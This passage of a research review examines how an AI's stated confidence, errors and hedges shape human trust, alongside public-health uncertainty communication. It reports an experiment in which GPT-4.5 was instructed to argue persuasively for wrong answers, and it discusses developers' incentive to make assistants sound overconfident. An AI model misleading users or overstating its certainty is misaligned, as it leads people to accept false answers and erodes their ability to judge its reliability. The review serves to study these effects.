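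The researchers scored participants on how well they could tell the two categories apart, where zero was no better than guessing. Participants had averaged 0.95 without advice. With advice, they scored 2.0 in the first third of the session, between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was bad, and 2.0 again when it improved, so they evidently went back to using it as well as before. They did not follow the advice blindly, accepting 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the incorrect advice across the whole session.

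The participants' ratings of trust are harder to interpret. Peters and Scharlau conclude that trust fell once accuracy had dropped below 75% and did not recover when the advice improved. But in their abstract they report that trust rose after accuracy declined, and the signs in their table of regression results also fit a rise. The evidence about behaviour is therefore much firmer than the evidence about stated trust. If trust did fall, people can say they trust an AI less while using it as much as ever, and an opinion survey would be a misleading measure of how much they rely on it.

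The same experiment tested whether a warning would help. Half of the participants learned beforehand that some of the AI's errors might be obvious to humans, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The warning did not improve their performance. They gained slightly less from the correct advice than the other participants, and were at most marginally better at resisting the incorrect advice. People can't tell from such a general warning which answers to doubt, whereas Dzindolet's participants had learned why the aid might fail.

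### Machines that use words

Pump controllers and ordinary alarms give no estimate of their own accuracy. An alarm makes the same noise whether the danger is nearly certain or only possible. People in the classic experiments therefore had to form their expectations from the instructions, experience, or a general belief that machines are reliable. Peters and Scharlau deliberately left out any estimate of the AI's uncertainty so that only the correctness of the advice could affect the results.

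People who abandoned an aid after its first errors had usually set their own expectations too high. A chatbot that states 95% confidence creates a high expectation itself, and people may react similarly when it fails, but only experiments that vary the stated confidence can show whether they do. The closest finding in Lee and See's review is that software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to people with dominant personalities, while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". This does not show how people react when the software's advice turns out to be wrong.

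These experiments also leave out motive. In one, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan told some participants in a simulated pasteurisation plant that another person was running the pump, although the same automatic controller ran it for everyone. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the pump performed badly, but neither group had any reason to suspect that the controller or the supposed colleague was trying to mislead them. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. Users may therefore see dishonesty in a talking assistant's error when they would have put a pump's error down to a malfunction.

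## Experiments with AI advice that states its confidence

When an AI system tells people how sure it is, most of them take the figure at face value. If they never learn the right answers, they keep trusting an overconfident system and accept more wrong advice from it. If they learn the right answers, or someone warns them about the overconfidence, they trust the system less and may reject its good advice too. These findings come from experiments of 5 to 60 decisions, so they are weak evidence about trust over years.

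### Betting on an AI's answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how trust changes with repeated use in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They had people bet on the answers of a simulated AI system over 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up, and the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

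In an ordinary round, the AI had a 70% chance of being right. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these rounds calibrated, but the average confidence works out at about 57%, so the AI was about 13 points underconfident. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, since every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Someone who had worked this out could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. People in the control group, who saw only ordinary rounds, judged 89% correctly.

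A second group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers in a row at 70–100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly. A comparison of each person's bets before and after the errors also shows a drop of 1.4 cents.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The bets and judgements in the table come from the rounds after the errors.

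| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Judged correctly up to round 40 | Judged correctly after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

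A single error had no clear effect. Three or more errors lowered participants' bets, which had hardly recovered by the end of the session. Their judgement recovered better, at least after the longer runs of errors. After nine errors, they judged 72% of answers correctly up to round 40 and 84% after that. They had largely relearned how to read the AI's confidence but kept betting cautiously.

Some of this caution looks excessive. By the last round, a typical person in the five-error group had seen about 14 right answers at 70–85% confidence and two or three wrong ones, so the AI had been right about 85% of the time in that range. Wins and losses were the same size, so anyone more than half sure of a judgement could expect to earn most by betting the full 10 cents. But the AI had already had one bad run, and a careful person might allow for another.

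### What the bets leave open

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of overconfidence from the effect of error. The five confident answers were also wrong, and they lowered the AI's expected accuracy over the session from 70% to about 64%. No group saw five extra wrong answers given with low confidence, which would have shown how much the confidence mattered.

Another group saw five right answers given at only 10–40% confidence, which raised the AI's expected accuracy to about 73%. They still bet less than the control group, though confident errors reduced bets much more. Misleading confidence can therefore reduce trust even when the AI has become more accurate. But this AI had understated its confidence, so the result doesn't show how much of the five-error group's loss of trust came from overstated confidence.

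The bets also measure trust only indirectly. Participants bet on their own judgement of the AI's answer, so someone who was certain that the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents. A small bet meant that the participant found it hard to tell whether the AI was right, which is not quite the same as thinking it inaccurate.

Distrust spread from one subject to another. In another experiment, participants saw both trivia and mathematics questions, but the confident errors appeared in only one subject. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Users of a general-purpose chatbot deal with the same system whatever they ask, so confident errors about tax law could make them doubt its cooking advice.

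### Equal accuracy, different confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied only an AI system's stated confidence and kept its accuracy at 70%. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and could change their answer. People working alone got 65% right. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each group had 42 people, who did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 main tasks.

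In the first experiment, participants never learned the right answers. In the second, they read before practice whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each practice task whether their final answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Nobody received feedback during the main tasks.

The table compares the calibrated AI with the overconfident one. The misuse rate is how often people accepted wrong advice, and the disuse rate is how often they rejected good advice.

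| AI and help received | Recognised overconfidence | Trust in AI's accuracy | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no help | – | 5.2 | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| Overconfident, no help | 26% | 5.2 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Calibrated, label and feedback | – | 5.0 | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Overconfident, label and feedback | 74% | 4.4 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

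Without help, most people thought the overconfident AI's confidence was about right. They trusted its accuracy as much as the other group trusted the calibrated AI's, and they accepted more wrong advice. The AI overstated its confidence by ten points, which lowered its users' accuracy by almost five points.

With the label and feedback, most people recognised the overconfidence and accepted less wrong advice. But they also lost trust in the AI's accuracy, which was still 70%, and rejected more correct advice. They gained no more from the AI than people who didn't know about the problem (the difference between 7.2 and 8.0 points was not significant). Knowing that the confidence figures were too high did not help them tell which answers to doubt.

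The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of overconfidence on trust. Both groups used an equally accurate AI and received the same kind of feedback, yet participants rated their trust in the overconfident AI's accuracy 0.6 points lower. But the groups had read different labels, which may explain the whole difference. Participants who read that their AI was *unconfident* rated their trust in its accuracy at 4.4, the same as for the overconfident AI. Participants may have been reacting to being told of a defect rather than to being misled.

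Most of the effect probably came from the label, because ten practice tasks are too few to reveal a ten-point gap. The overconfident AI would typically get seven right instead of eight, and even a perfectly calibrated one would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. The label also exaggerated the AI's overconfidence. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People who took the example literally had good reason to discount the AI's advice heavily.

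Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments one after the other, so they did not randomly assign participants to receive the help. Differences between the two groups could explain part of the contrast, but probably not the rise from 26% to 74% in the share who recognised the overconfidence.

### What users infer from fluent answers

Most chatbot answers don't state a percentage confidence, so users have to infer from the text how reliable they are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between perceived and actual reliability. It used answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. Across two experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers with their explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models had answered between 50% and 63%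 of the selected questions correctly.

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, mostly because their estimates were too high. They were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than other participants.

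The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave higher estimates when the model said it was "sure" than when it said it was "somewhat sure" or "not sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), but the extra words did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This gives some support to the earlier conjecture that fluent prose affects people the way a confident posture does.

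The way Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions probably enlarged the gap. They sampled about equally from each level of the models' internal confidence, so participants unknowingly saw more doubtful answers than users normally would. The size of the gap may therefore be quite different for current chatbots. The effects of wording and length depend less on the choice of questions. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap.

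Explicit confidence labels have a similar influence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about a quarter of them. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and was misleading on seven.

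The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was justified, but by only 2 when the label was misleading. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87. They rated advice with a justified label 2.21 and advice with a misleading one 2.09. The AI's stated confidence therefore affected the ratings about five times as much as whether that confidence was justified, probably because participants had no right answers to check the labels against.

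This experiment provides little evidence about trust in a source that is consistently overconfident, because every participant received both fitting and misleading labels from the same AI. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

### Feedback on the adviser's record

Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted more misdiagnoses when their trust was high, even though they received feedback after every problem. But there were only 20 doctors, and the analysis pooled their decisions, so a few habitually trusting doctors could account for much of the result.

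Srinivasan and Thomason tested an overconfident AI only on laypeople, who answered school science questions. The AI's average confidence was about 72% and its accuracy was 64%. This gap of about 8 points is close to the 9-point average for the 11 language models in the calibration tests. Users reported low trust more often with this AI than with a calibrated one on the same kind of questions. But the calibrated AI was right 71% of the time, so its greater accuracy could explain the difference.

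Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback more directly, although they varied the assistant's accuracy and not its stated confidence. Students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. (The first two experiments also included an assistant that was right half the time.)

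The fifth conversation was the test, because in it the assistant always disagreed with the student's answer. In the first two experiments, the conversation was about a question the student felt unsure about. In the third, the student had answered the question correctly with about 95% confidence, so the assistant had to argue for a false answer. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer.

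| Experiment and feedback | Student's view before the last conversation | Assistant right so far | Assistant wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | Unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2, without feedback | Unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | Sure and right | 67% | 21% |
| 3, without feedback | Sure and right | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback followed the unreliable assistant much less often, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most convincing because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

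Feedback can also make a reliable assistant's next confident error more harmful, because people have justifiably come to trust it. In the third experiment, two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant give four right answers then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when it disagreed. Without feedback, 38% did.

The students relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation and became more sceptical only after evidence of error. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust experts.

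The assistant was more persuasive when it could argue for its answer, although a good record also made its bare assertions more persuasive. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message giving the supposedly correct answer. The message sounded certain, but it gave no reasons and students could not discuss it. They adopted the assistant's false answer in 17% of cases, compared with 42% after a conversation.

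### Mistake or deceit?

Jones and colleagues also asked the students why the assistant might have said false things. In the first experiment, where students received feedback, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. On average, they considered the true explanation, that the assistant had been deliberately instructed to argue for a wrong answer, only slightly more likely (5.9) than the explanation that it "made errors or had incorrect information" (5.7).

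The students had learned from outcome feedback that the assistant was wrong, but not why. People who discover a series of honest, overconfident errors may be just as unsure of the motive and could wrongly suspect deceit. However, the students had been told in the consent form that the study involved some deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

Participants in the betting experiment and the photograph experiment were not asked about the AI's motives. They may have concluded that the AI was incompetent, badly designed or dishonest, and the drop in trust would look the same in the data in each case. These experiments therefore can't show whether a confident error by an AI does more damage to competence trust or to integrity trust.

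### How much feedback it takes

The results of these experiments are consistent if people hold overconfidence against a source only after seeing evidence of it. Without that evidence, they treat high confidence as a sign of accuracy and rely on the source more. The betting experiment suggests that high confidence makes people distrust a source once they have seen that it is overconfident. But feedback makes a difference only when there is enough of it to show that the source's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

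The betting experiment supplied very strong evidence of overconfidence. The five errors came at an average confidence of about 85%, and a calibrated source would get five such claims all wrong only about once in 13,000 times. The ten practice tasks in the photograph experiment supplied almost no such evidence. If a source claims 80% confidence and gets seven answers right and three wrong, the listener who keeps score should multiply the odds that its true accuracy is 70% rather than 80% by only 1.3.

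That listener would need about 106 checked answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the source is overconfident. If she checked one answer in twenty, she would need to receive about 2,100 answers, or seven months' worth at ten a day. Because the average gap of language models is also around ten points, most users are probably in much the same position as the participants in the photograph experiment who received no help. Their overconfident assistant will lead them to accept more wrong advice for months before their own experience gives them a reason to trust it less.

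Even if confident errors are rare on average, someone who moves from easy questions to a hard, unfamiliar subject may meet several in one afternoon. If she checks them, her experience will resemble that of the five-error group. Public warnings can also substitute for personal experience. The label in the photograph experiment changed people's behaviour although the outcomes alone could not have done so. A newspaper report that an assistant is overconfident might have a similar effect, but it could also lead readers to reject good advice.

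This account combines results from different experiments. Jones and colleagues randomised feedback but also varied accuracy. Li and colleagues varied confidence but combined feedback with a label. A direct test would hold accuracy constant, randomise confidence and feedback separately, and let participants notice the overconfidence for themselves.

### From minutes to years

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that as few as five misleading examples have a long-term effect on trust. But their sessions took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 rounds without recovery lasted about five minutes. The experiment shows that trust did not return within minutes of the errors, but not whether people would still have been wary the next morning. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer intervals between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

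Errors are also much further apart in ordinary use. In the experiment, the five confident errors arrived in about half a minute. The user in the earlier example, who discovers about 36 errors a year, would take about 50 days to discover five, and would receive about 400 right answers in that time. The experiment varied the number of errors but not the time between them. Since one error had no clear effect on bets, the effect of each discovery might fade before the next, or she might remember them all and lose patience at the fifth.

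Participants in these experiments could not switch to another AI, so the hot stove effect could not occur. In the betting experiment, people who had lost trust still saw 45 more rounds, in which they could regain it. Real users can leave, which would also distort measurements that cover only current users. If the most disappointed people leave first, average trust among those who remain could rise even while the public as a whole becomes more distrustful.

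Feedback in daily life is slower and harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late and depend on many other things. Someone whose job application fails learns little about whether the chatbot's advice on the covering letter was bad. When outcomes are this unclear, overconfidence may keep increasing reliance for years.

The stakes were also lower in the betting game, where an error on an invented question cost a participant only a few cents. A confident error about a medicine can cause permanent harm. One such error might end a person's trust for good, even though a single error in the game had no clear effect on trust.

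Long experience could also improve people's judgement. Participants who had seen nine confident errors became noticeably better at telling when the AI was right, even though they had only a few minutes to learn. Regular users of an assistant have years to learn on which subjects it is reliable and on which it gives confident but unreliable answers, provided they check its answers often enough and the developer doesn't replace the assistant before they have learned this.

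## Experiments on admitting uncertainty

A source that admits uncertainty usually loses little trust at first if it gives a range of figures, and more if it says only that its figure may be wrong. If the claim later proves wrong, people tend to trust that source more than one that sounded certain. But admitting uncertainty can immediately make some people less willing to take a vaccine or use an AI system again. The evidence for the later advantage in trust is weaker than the evidence for the immediate effects, because the clearest test simulated a week in one online session.

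### What a caveat costs at once

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

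The table combines the four experiments. It gives each change in trust in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary.

| How the text admitted uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A randomly chosen reader of the plain figure would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the vague statement about 65% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the range 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The vague statement clearly lowered trust in the source only in the first experiment.

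Lower trust in the number is partly a correction, because anyone who had taken the unemployment figure as exact was trusting it too much. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that adjusting is reasonable. But the vague statement lowered trust more than the range did, although both described the same uncertainty. The researchers suggest that a precise range makes people less likely to take the admission as a sign of incompetence. Readers also paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. In the second experiment, people thought the number was about equally uncertain whether they saw the narrowest range or the widest, which was four times as wide.

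Adding a cautious word to a number, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not reduce readers' trust, but it also did not make them see the number as more uncertain.

The researchers then tested a real news article on the BBC News website, which on 15 October 2019 showed readers one of three versions of a report that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. One version gave only the figure, another called it "estimated", and the third added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw only the figure, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7, so the result is weaker evidence about sources that people distrust.

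Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. But an average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the reverse.

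### Accepting a vaccine and trusting the authorities

The downside of openness is easier to see with vaccine advice, which people are asked to act on, than with unemployment figures. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes pre-registered experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Open communication about a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

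Admitting a drawback is not quite the same as admitting uncertainty, because a side effect can be well established. But an official faces a similar choice in both cases, since openness may reduce the number of people who get vaccinated this month while increasing the number who believe the health service next year.

Disclosing uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust among doubters, whom officials most need to persuade. In a trial summarised by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 UK adults each read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccination in April 2021. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website. Researchers also rewrote the message to balance benefits against risks and disclose uncertainties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the balanced message was no less trustworthy, and was slightly more trustworthy to people who were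 neutral or negative about the vaccine.

### When the claim turns out to be wrong

In November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half, chosen at random, read that it was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government "may be able" to lift restrictions. Everyone then imagined finding, a week later, that the most reliable research put the effectiveness nearer to 40%.

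At first, there was no detectable difference between people who read the certain announcement and those who read the uncertain one, either in trust in the representative or in willingness to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had read the certain announcement. Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell further, although the resulting difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

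The cautious representative was also wrong, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. Admitting that the data were limited probably protected him, much as the hesitant witnesses kept their credibility after making a mistake. But the two announcements differed in several ways. The certain one made a firmer promise about restrictions, and some participants may have been reacting to that promise rather than to the misplaced precision.

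Participants also only imagined the week's delay. Batteux and colleagues point out that people who really wait a week may forget the first announcement and so see no conflict. But news coverage of a pandemic may remind them of it.

Earlier experiments that Batteux and colleagues review are mostly consistent with theirs. After learning that a terrorist attack had occurred, people found forecasters who had communicated uncertainty more credible and less to blame. Investors had less trust in financial forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but did not withdraw their money. In a study of geological forecasts, forecasters lost similar amounts of credibility after an unlikely event whether they had expressed certainty or uncertainty. A very uncertain message about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic, which included the words "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", immediately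 lowered both trust and willingness to get vaccinated.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on pandemic model projections, with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but a later reversal of the projections could reduce that gain or even lower trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts. An overconfident source may therefore lose only what it had gained and end up no worse off than a cautious one. In Batteux and colleagues' experiment, however, the overconfident source gained nothing at first and ended up worse off than the cautious one.

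Whether a source should add a caveat depends on how likely its claim is to fail. Suppose that, compared with giving no range, giving one lowers trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations if the claim holds up and raises it by 0.34 if the claim fails. The range is then worth giving when the chance of failure is above about 8%. If a vague caveat lowers trust by 0.21 when the claim holds up and has the same benefit when it fails, the chance of failure would have to be above about 38%. These effects come from different experiments on different topics, so the percentages are only illustrative. They suggest that a source with good reason to be 95% sure can leave out the caveat, while one that is 70% sure would do better to give a range.

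Some of the damage may spread beyond the source. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. People can be wrong about why their opinions changed, and everyone in the survey was already hesitant, so this is weak evidence about the wider public.

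### AI systems that say "I'm not sure"

An AI system's wording strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% even when the opening was "I would answer it's". The percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

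Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedged AI answers affected people who could also look things up. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Those answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI systems, but it is less dated as evidence about their users. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. In two of the groups, half of its answers included a hedge.

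| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1–5) | Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 | 3.90 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 75% | 73% | 2.91 | 3.86 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 78% | 68% | 3.36 | 4.00 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – | – |

The first-person hedge made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Neither hedge changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, but the first-person one made them less keen to use it. As with the vaccine, admitting uncertainty reduced people's willingness to use the product more than it hurt their opinion of the source.

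Participants also explained the two hedges differently. About 21% of those who saw the first-person version attributed the hedge to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal one. Those who saw the impersonal hedge more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. A few participants suspected the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance, with a warning that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

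### Hedges that carry information

A caveat attached to every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 answers right and says "I might be mistaken" each time. A user with time to check 40 answers has to pick them at random, and will find about 12 of the 30 errors. Now suppose the assistant hedges only 40 answers, 16 of them right, and states the other 60 plainly, 54 of them right. The same user can check the hedged answers and find 24 errors. The assistant still gets 70 answers right, and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.79) is typical of current methods.

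The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study gave no information about whether an answer was right, because the researchers placed them without regard to accuracy. The hedges still seem to have helped, probably because they prompted people to check. With the first-person version, participants searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% on questions the AI got right.

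That trade-off was worthwhile only because the AI was wrong half the time. If the effects stayed the same, a hedge placed at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The estimates are exploratory and imprecise, so this threshold is very rough. But a blanket caveat is clearly a worse idea for an accurate assistant than for an inaccurate one, and people would probably stop noticing it after a few weeks.

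In a May 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues propose *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that the doubt a model expresses about an answer should match its internal uncertainty about that answer. The model should hedge if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again, and answer plainly if it would repeat itself. They treat this as part of *metacognition*, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. A model with this ability could also decide when to search for information instead of answering from memory.

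The proposal is partly a response to the problem that *abstention*, or declining to answer, withholds correct answers along with errors. A model that hedges can still offer its doubtful answers as possibilities. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, Yona and colleagues find that most leading models seldom refuse to answer and so make many errors, while the more cautious ones lose correct answers. They estimate that models could avoid errors by abstaining, without losing many correct answers, only at an AUROC of about 0.95, well above what any method they know of achieves on such questions.

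They expect faithful uncertainty to be easier to achieve than complete accuracy, because a model only has to match its words to its own internal state. Training it is still difficult. Developers teach hedging with fixed sets of examples, but what a model knows changes during training. An example that teaches it to say "I don't know" about something it does know trains it to express false doubt. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of how uncertain it is. And faithful uncertainty would not prevent "honest mistakes", the errors that a model repeats every time. Users would still encounter these, and might be less alert to them if they had learned to treat an unhedged answer as safe.

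Yona and colleagues write that hedging can make models more trustworthy without making them less useful, citing Kim and colleagues among others. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that people relied less on wrong answers when the system hedged, but it doesn't show that they trusted the system more. It also can't show whether they would have forgiven a hedged error months later.

### Opponents and impatient users

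Officials may worry that opponents will exploit any doubt they admit. In their fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues used figures on migration to the UK, a subject on which opinion is divided. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less, but an admission of uncertainty affected them no differently from other participants. This is reassuring about hostile readers, but the experiment did not test what happens when politicians exploit the uncertainty, since the article participants read did not quote anyone attacking the figures.

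Kreps and Kriner tested criticism from politicians and found that it undermined trust in science more when it came from Democrats than from Republicans, perhaps because Americans expected Democrats to side with the scientists. Critics can therefore damage trust, but hiding uncertainty is a poor defence against them, because a failed prediction is more useful to them than a caveat. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* notes that some critics of the pandemic models objected to how modellers had handled uncertainty as well as to the wrong numbers. In Petersen's experiments, vague reassurance didn't prevent conspiracy theories either.

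AI developers have a similar commercial worry, that users will prefer a product that sounds sure. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this, since some hedges made people less willing to use the AI. Yona and colleagues reply that hedges need not get in the way, because an assistant could flag one doubtful date or line of code and leave the rest of its answer plain. They present this as an argument rather than a finding about users, but some evidence supports it. The impersonal hedge didn't reduce people's wish to use the AI. Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment with a music recommendation system, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most. Users may dislike frequent, uninformative hedging more than hedging itself.

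Even so, a well-calibrated product may lose customers before they see its value. In the experiments with human advisers, people preferred the confident one until they learned of a mistake. A new user comparing two assistants for ten minutes is unlikely to notice many mistakes, and may choose the one that sounds more confident.

### Why sounding certain can pay

Suppose a developer earns a little more from each answer if its assistant sounds sure, and the user discovers an error in one answer out of 100, as in the earlier example. Overconfidence is then profitable unless each discovered error costs the developer more than 100 times the extra earnings from one confident answer. If users come to distrust all AI assistants and the damage falls equally on five companies, the developer at fault bears only a fifth of it. The total damage from each discovered error would then have to exceed 500 times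 those extra earnings before honesty became more profitable.

The incentive is stronger because the sale appears in this quarter's accounts, while the loss of trust may come after the developer has replaced the model or the manager has changed jobs. Benchmarks that reward guessing also strengthen the incentive. Yona and colleagues add that developers are often unwilling to give up the correct answers that a more cautious model would withhold.

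An official who needs people to get vaccinated in the next month is in a similar position. Her campaign is judged by how many do, and if the vaccine disappoints, her successor may have to deal with the distrust. She may therefore have good reason not to be open about uncertainty, even if she knows that openness is better for the health service in the long run.

Some experts, however, may avoid admitting uncertainty for fear of losing trust, when they would lose hardly any. Batteux and colleagues report that doctors are less likely to say they would discuss uncertainty if they expect patients to react badly, and most doctors do expect this. Van der Bles and colleagues describe journalists who regularly leave scientific uncertainty out of their stories. Their results suggest that, for a statistic with a clear range, these doctors and journalists could be more open without losing the public's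 trust. Experts who correctly judge that they benefit from overconfidence are harder to change, because better evidence about audiences won't alter who is harmed later.

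## Public warnings and reassurances that proved wrong

When officials are wrong in public, the damage to trust ranges from severe to barely detectable. It was greatest after assurances about British beef and about a dengue vaccine in the Philippines. In both cases, people feared for their own or their children's lives and suspected that someone had hidden the danger. False tornado warnings have had weaker and disputed effects, and the central banks that misjudged inflation in 2021 lost public confidence for many reasons besides their forecasts. In all four cases, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of overconfidence from the effect of the harm that followed.

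### Tornado warnings in the United States

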